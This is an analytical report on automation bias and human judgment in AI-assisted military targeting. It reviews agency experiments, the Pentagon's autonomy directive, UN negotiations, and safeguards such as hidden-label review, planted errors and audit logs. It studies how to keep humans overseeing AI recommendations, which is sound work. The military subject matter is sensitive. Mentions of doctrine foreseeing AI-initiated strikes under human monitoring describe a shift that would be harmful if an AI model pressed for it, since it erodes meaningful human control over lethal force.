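Cummings argues that a computer interface can be a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions. Some of this distance is physical, as when a crew launches a missile from 1,000 miles away. But people can also see the computer as the one who decides. Doctors who follow a program's prediction that treatment is futile, for example, may feel that the program ended the patient's life support. Cummings also criticises a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because it could make planning deaths feel like a game.

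She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. By her account, 35% refused when the victim was in another room and 70% when they could see him. The 70% figure comes from a version in which participants also had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When he was only in the same room, 60% refused. Distance still made a large difference, but the participants were civilians obeying a person, and no machine advised them.

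Screens can also reduce the distance between operators and victims, since a drone camera can show an operator far more of a victim's life than a bomber crew would see. *Bad, mad, and cooked* warns that people who work with AI may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress over having taken part in something they believe was wrong. This would not be a concern if interfaces always protected people from their conscience.

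Civilian research more directly supports the idea that machines can make wrongdoing easier. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, who were less honest when they delegated tasks to AI. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, the more generous participants were more likely to involve an AI in splitting money. A moral buffer may therefore appeal most to people who would feel worst about acting selfishly themselves.

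### Feeling responsible under orders and with automation

Psychologists study a related feeling, the sense of agency, or the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. They can ask people about it or measure it indirectly. When people choose to press a key, the delay before the resulting tone seems shorter than when the movement is involuntary, so a longer estimate of the delay suggests a weaker sense of agency.

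Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, tested 36 women in groups of three. One woman could earn five cents each time she gave another a painful electric shock. In some rounds she chose freely, and in others the third woman gave her orders. Women felt much less responsible when following orders than when choosing freely. Their estimates of the delay between their action and its outcome also rose from 437 to 487 milliseconds, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. The women giving the orders did not seem to gain the agency that the others lost, since their estimates were almost the same whether they commanded or just watched. But they still knew that they were responsible for the shocks, and rated their responsibility at 81.5%.

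In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people with no flying expertise guide a simulated aircraft around other traffic. The experiment had four levels of automation. An autopilot did more of the work at each successive level, and at the highest the participants only watched.

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, the closest test to a real strike, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 Belgian cadets play drone operators. In the difficult trials, five allied soldiers would die if the cadet spared an enemy, while attacking him might kill up to 30. For example, an attack with a 30% chance of killing ten allies would kill three on average, so attacking was better than holding fire. The cadets worked first with a basic display, then with a scale that showed the risk, and finally with a recommendation to attack or not.

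| Participants | What reduced their control | Stated responsibility or control | Indirect measure of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 civilian women | Another participant's orders | Fell from 89% to 41% | Fell |
| 13 people with no flying expertise | More automation | Fell at every level | Fell at every level |
| 31 military cadets | More help from software | Fell from 84 to 72 to 59, on a scale from −100 to 100 | No significant change |

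The cadets felt less responsible as the software did more, but they did not attack significantly more or less often. This is some evidence against the fear that people who feel less responsible will kill more readily, though the study was small and the only bystanders were allied soldiers. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, the indirect measure rose in morally difficult trials although the cadets said they felt less responsible, and neither measure shows how responsible a person actually is.

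Military life may also affect people's sense of agency. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) repeated the shock experiment with groups of 27 to 39 people. Junior cadets and privates showed no significant difference in agency between choosing freely and obeying orders. Junior cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilian students, even when free to choose. Senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when choosing freely than when obeying orders, so officer training may strengthen the sense of agency. However, the study compared different people rather than following the same people through training, and the orders came from a person rather than a machine.

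Two findings suggest that machines do not always weaken a person's sense of agency. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) had civilians order shocks through either a person or a simple robot, and the civilians' sense of agency did not differ between the two. The robot only carried out orders and gave no advice. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) report that automation often lowers the sense of agency, but that players of a difficult game felt more agency when a computer ignored only their wrong commands. Operators may therefore feel more in control when a system catches their errors than when it makes the choice for them.

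### Moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term "moral deskilling" for the fear that people who leave ethical decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them. Dobos and colleagues compare this ability to a muscle. Without practice, a soldier may lose the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it and act on his conclusion. He would then be unprepared when the software failed or gave bad advice, and perhaps also after he left the army.

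Optimists argue that software can help soldiers tell fighters from civilians and make better decisions under pressure. War on the Rocks imagines a drone in the role of Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who intervened in the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. The drone might coach soldiers who were about to commit a crime, or even stop them.

There is little evidence that AI support either improves or weakens moral judgment. The Australian cadets in Dobos's experiment made about the same decisions with and without AI labels, so the labels neither helped them nor visibly weakened their judgment. In Salatino's study, cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses 94.1% of the time with the basic display, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with a recommendation. Only the difference between the last two was statistically significant. Finding the best option was mostly arithmetic,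 so following the recommendation did not require or improve moral judgment. Neither experiment lasted long enough for a skill to fade.

Both sides could also be right. Suppose soldiers make the wrong moral choice in 5% of cases on their own and 2% with software, but after years of using it they make the wrong choice in 10% of cases without it. They would still make fewer mistakes overall if the software was unavailable less than 37.5% of the time. But it might be unavailable in the hardest cases, such as when a patrol has lost its connection and has to decide what to do with prisoners.

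The kind of help software gives probably matters more than the amount. Software that flags a child in a doorway helps the soldier judge for himself, whereas software that labels a strike proportionate makes the judgment for him. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* treats debriefings, in which trainees give their reasons and face the moral compromises they made, as essential to learning. If a trainee's only reason for a strike was that the software recommended it, the debriefing would show that he had left the judgment to the software.

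### The blame for overruling a machine

An operator who doubts a machine may still follow it because he expects more blame for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly following it. Suppose one officer follows a false alarm and shoots down a friendly aircraft, while another overrules a correct alarm and lets a missile kill ten people. The first can say in his defense that he followed the machine and his training, and that colleagues would have done the same. The second made the decision alone, and the log will show that the right answer was on his screen. American physicians who prescribe against NarxCare's output face a similar risk.

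The available research does not directly test how people judge a human who followed or rejected a machine's advice. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017) compared how people judged a human pilot, an autonomous drone and an AI that had to decide whether to strike a terrorist compound. Launching the missile put a child's life at risk, while cancelling the strike risked a terrorist attack.

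Tossell and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people blamed humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction. If this applies to operators, overruling the machine will not always be the riskier choice. An operator who shoots a civilian after the machine advised him to hold fire has acted and ignored correct advice, so he would probably receive the most blame. An operator who holds fire after the machine correctly advised him to shoot has also ignored good advice, but people may judge him less harshly because he did not act.

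Researchers could test this by giving officers on mock inquiry boards the same accident and changing only what the machine recommended and whether the operator followed it. They should also ask operators how much blame they would expect in each case. Even if boards blamed operators equally for wrongly following the machine and wrongly overriding it, an operator who expected more blame for overriding it might approve a target he doubted.

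## Rules and training meant to keep human judgment in command

It is fair to blame an operator for trusting a machine only if he had the time, training and information to question it. Governments have written rules meant to provide these. But the main American rule covers weapons and leaves out most of the software that recommends what to attack, and the United Nations has only just agreed to start drafting rules. Some training and review procedures reduce over-reliance in experiments, though researchers have tested most of them on civilians rather than on the staff who review targets.

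### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. An officer could exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by deciding where and when to activate a system that then fires without further approval.

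Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, which seems to include Patriot and Aegis when they intercept missiles. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's other requirements. Their interfaces must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. According to the fuller text in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the armed services must also certify that operators have been trained, and must keep reviewing that training so that operators and commanders understand what a system cannot do. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked this understanding, having learned little about false alarms.

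The interface rule would have been useful for Maven too, since some staff reportedly thought Maven was checking for outdated intelligence when it was not. But the directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers a missile battery's own software that ranks targets for the operator, but apparently not a separate platform that sends the same ranking to an officer at headquarters.

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and called for yearly reviews after that. No updated version appears to be public. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update and asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders'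 and operators' ability to use their judgment.

Some members of Congress want to close the gap on decision support. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. The Senate version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgment. That is the directive's vaguest phrase, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the Senate text does not explain what such judgment would look like.

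CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes broadening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that commands weapons. This would help cover agents that direct an attack by themselves. The new definition may not cover Lavender or Maven, because it still depends on the software's ability to select and engage targets without further human intervention, and in both cases a person approved the target.

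### Rules that cover decision support

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to decision-support systems as well as weapons. They require personnel to use appropriate judgment and care, understand the technology well enough for their role, and remain responsible for its use. A 2021 memo turned similar principles into six tenets, which include monitoring systems after deployment.

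The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all the projects, and some were at an early stage. More worrying, the office that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

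The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It says countries should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration covers decision support, but it is not legally binding and has no procedure for checking whether countries follow it. The Japanese defence ministry's first AI policy, from 2024, similarly calls for human involvement because AI's role is to assist human judgment.

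| Instrument | Legal force | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | No, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| Pentagon AI principles | Department policy | Yes |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | Yes |
| Planned UN instrument | Undecided | Probably not |

The general law of war applies whatever tools an army uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, though many states regard this duty as binding on everyone. The protocol also does not specify how much checking is feasible when software nominates hundreds of targets a day.

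### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to write it. The conference did not decide whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, and the group will also make a recommendation on that.

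UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on one, even though 163 states had supported such negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement despite that majority.

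The experts can build on their working drafts from 2024 and 2025, which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on the kinds of target a weapon may attack and on where, for how long and on what scale it may operate. Such limits would have been useful for a system like Patriot. For instance, a battery could be allowed to fire automatically only at ballistic missiles and only during a missile attack. However, the drafts concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so an army that had a person approve each name on a list like Lavender's could stay outside the new rules, however little that person checked.

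### Whether approval proves control

This weakness was a subject of a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research institutions. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

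An approval shows that the reviewer had the authority to refuse, but not that he had the evidence or the time to know when he should. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. The first reads the files and rejects 50 targets, 40 of them wrong. The second rejects 50 at random, of which two or three are wrong on average. Both officers were in the loop for every target and approved 95% of them, but the first approved ten wrong targets and the second about 47.

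In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an official says that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". This is a good answer to the fear that software might attack without permission, and it identifies who is accountable, but it is equally true of both officers in the example.

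The same report describes a revised targeting doctrine that the military approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine treats human-in-the-loop systems as current practice but foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous ones. This is consistent with the official's statement, which is about the present. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

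Some targeting decisions also require more than identifying the target correctly. In British targeting, a legal adviser answers whether forces *could* lawfully strike, and a policy adviser answers whether they *should*, according to War on the Rocks. In the article's hypothetical example, an enemy commander is secretly discussing a ceasefire. Software might identify him correctly and estimate the civilian harm accurately, but killing him could still be a mistake because it would end the talks. The article recommends that allied governments agree now on which judgments must stay human. This would be more useful than a general promise of human approval because the approving officer would know what to decide.

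### Teaching people how a system fails

Most of the rules rely on training, and there is some evidence that training helps. In another experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, teaching people about automation bias reduced their commission errors in a simulated flight task, but not their omission errors. Someone who knows that advice can be wrong may check the advice he receives more carefully, but knowing this doesn't prompt him to check when the system gives no advice. If the same is true of targeting staff, a lecture on automation bias would do more to prevent errors caused by wrong recommendations than errors caused by missing warnings.

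Experiencing automation failures during training seems to work better than being warned about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated technical process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The study was small, however, and even the more thorough group did not check everything they should have.

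The experience of Tesla drivers shows how little a written warning can achieve. In 2016, in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel, according to Kahn and colleagues. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to give them a software update with more prominent alerts. Drivers did not have to train, and they could skip the summary of changes. Four months later the US road safety agency opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. Drawing on case studies rather than a trial, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, which for a targeting system could mean a practical test on its known failures.

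Evidence from military participants is weaker. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but they had not been randomly assigned to training. Dobos and colleagues warned all their cadets about wrong labels, so they had no unwarned group for comparison. The June memorandum requires a national security curriculum on AI, and giving it to randomly chosen units first would be an inexpensive way to test whether it changes what staff do.

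### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who has already written down an answer has something to compare with the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Taken together, these last three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. Busy officers might therefore try to avoid such a step.

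People can abandon a judgment even if they made it before seeing a machine's advice. Holbrook's participants also answered first, and they still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. No group saw the robot's advice first, so the experiments cannot show how much the order mattered.

The better argument for the procedure may be that it reveals disagreement. If an analyst sees the label "naval facility" and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether he recognised the site or repeated the label. If he writes "school" before the label appears, his answer stays on record even if he later changes his mind, and someone else can look into the difference.

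### Second reviewers and explanations

In the same flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs missed unflagged problems and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. Two people at one screen can each assume the other is checking. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they work separately and, as the Minab case suggests, look at different evidence.

Explanations are a more doubtful remedy, though Directive 3000.09 requires that relevant personnel be able to explain a weapon's technology. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, newcomers to AI who read an explanation followed wrong answers almost as often as right ones. An explanation can be fluent but wrong, and a hurried reader may treat it as proof that the software has done the analysis. A fact that can be checked, such as "the newest image is seven years old", is safer because it shows the reader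 what to look for. An explanation such as "this is a military site because of its layout and position near the harbour" encourages agreement.

*Black Box Warfare* is one of the few studies to test how more detailed information affects military personnel, but it measured their willingness to approve strikes, not their accuracy.

### Planted errors and audit records

Airport screening software already plants errors by adding pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then telling screeners whether they caught them. One reason for doing this is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

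Wrong targets are probably rare too, so reviewers may miss many of them for the same reason. If ten of 1,000 real records were wrong, planting 20 false ones among them would raise the share of wrong records from 1% to about 3%. That may be too little to keep reviewers alert, but it would give a rough measure of how many errors they catch. If they caught 12 of the 20, their true rate could be from about 39% to 78%. If they caught 60 of 100, the range would narrow to between 50% and 69%. An army would also need a reliable way to remove each false record before it could reach a pilot. There seems to be no published trial of this method with targeting staff.

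Audit records cannot stop an error as it happens, but people need them to learn much from it. After an American strike in Kabul in 2021 killed civilians by mistake, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. A similar review may be impossible if nobody recorded what the software contributed. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for records of the decisions that operators, commanders and legal advisers make, in a form that outsiders can review.

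A record that shows only the machine's advice and the final decision may discourage an officer from overruling the machine. Adding the officer's first judgment, the files he opened and the time he spent would let an investigator tell a reasoned refusal from a guess.

### One target review from start to finish

Doctrine gives units little detail about how to organise such checks. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, ends with five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide any. The procedure below is a separate illustration for fixed sites like the one in Minab, and its rates and times are invented.

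Software nominates 1,000 sites, ten of which are wrongly labelled. For each site, an imagery analyst first sees only the coordinates and the most recent image, without the software's label, its confidence score or the old file. The analyst spends five minutes on the image and writes down what the site appears to be, or that he cannot tell. The label appears only after he has recorded his answer, which he can no longer edit.

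The site goes to a second analyst if the two answers differ, if the first analyst could not tell, or if the newest image is more than 30 days old. The second analyst sees the competing answers but not which one came from the software. He has 30 minutes and must use at least one source outside the original file, such as a public map or the website of whatever occupies the building. He also gets a random 5% of the remaining sites, so that he sees some errors that the first analyst and the software share. A site sent to him stays off the strike list until he signs his conclusion.

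Suppose every site has a recent image, and the first analysts catch seven of the ten wrong labels but also question 10% of the 990 correct ones. The workload would then be as follows.

| Step | Sites | Minutes per site | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment with the label hidden | 1,000 | 5 | 83 |
| Second check after a disagreement or doubt | 106 | 30 | 53 |
| Second check of a random 5% of the rest | 45 | 30 | 23 |
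| Total | | | 159 |

If the second check corrects nine out of ten of the wrong labels it reviews, the procedure removes about six of the ten wrong sites and leaves about four. Each removal takes roughly 25 hours of work. The second analysts spend most of their time on correct targets, but nearly 7% of the sites sent to them because of disagreement or doubt are wrong, compared with 1% of the whole list.

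The age limit for images could easily become the most time-consuming part. If 600 of the sites had no recent image, the second checks on those alone would take 300 hours, and someone would first have to obtain recent images. A commander under pressure might then raise the limit from 30 days to a year, and the audit record should show that he did so.

The procedure suits some targets much better than others. An analyst can recognise a football pitch without seeing the software's assessment, but he cannot judge from a photograph whether a man is a militant. For a list of people, he would need to review the intercepts and other raw intelligence without seeing the score, which would take much longer than five minutes. An air defence crew with a minute to act could not use the procedure, and would have to rely instead on decisions made beforehand about when the system may fire.

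A fair trial would compare this procedure with one that takes the same time. For 1,000 sites, 159 hours is about nine and a half minutes per site, and analysts who see the label from the start might use that time just as well. Researchers could randomly assign serving analysts to the two methods and plant the same false records in both.

Lack of time is also the usual objection to any such review. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, but that assumes reviewers take the targets one after another. Twenty analysts working in parallel could complete all 159 hours of checks in a single eight-hour shift. Five analysts could check only about 250 sites a day. Slowing down is not a complete remedy, since time pressure did not make Rosbach's pathologists or the participants in the Wharton experiments follow wrong advice more often. But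 a daily limit on targets, based on how many the staff can check, would at least stop a commander from approving sites that nobody has had time to look at.
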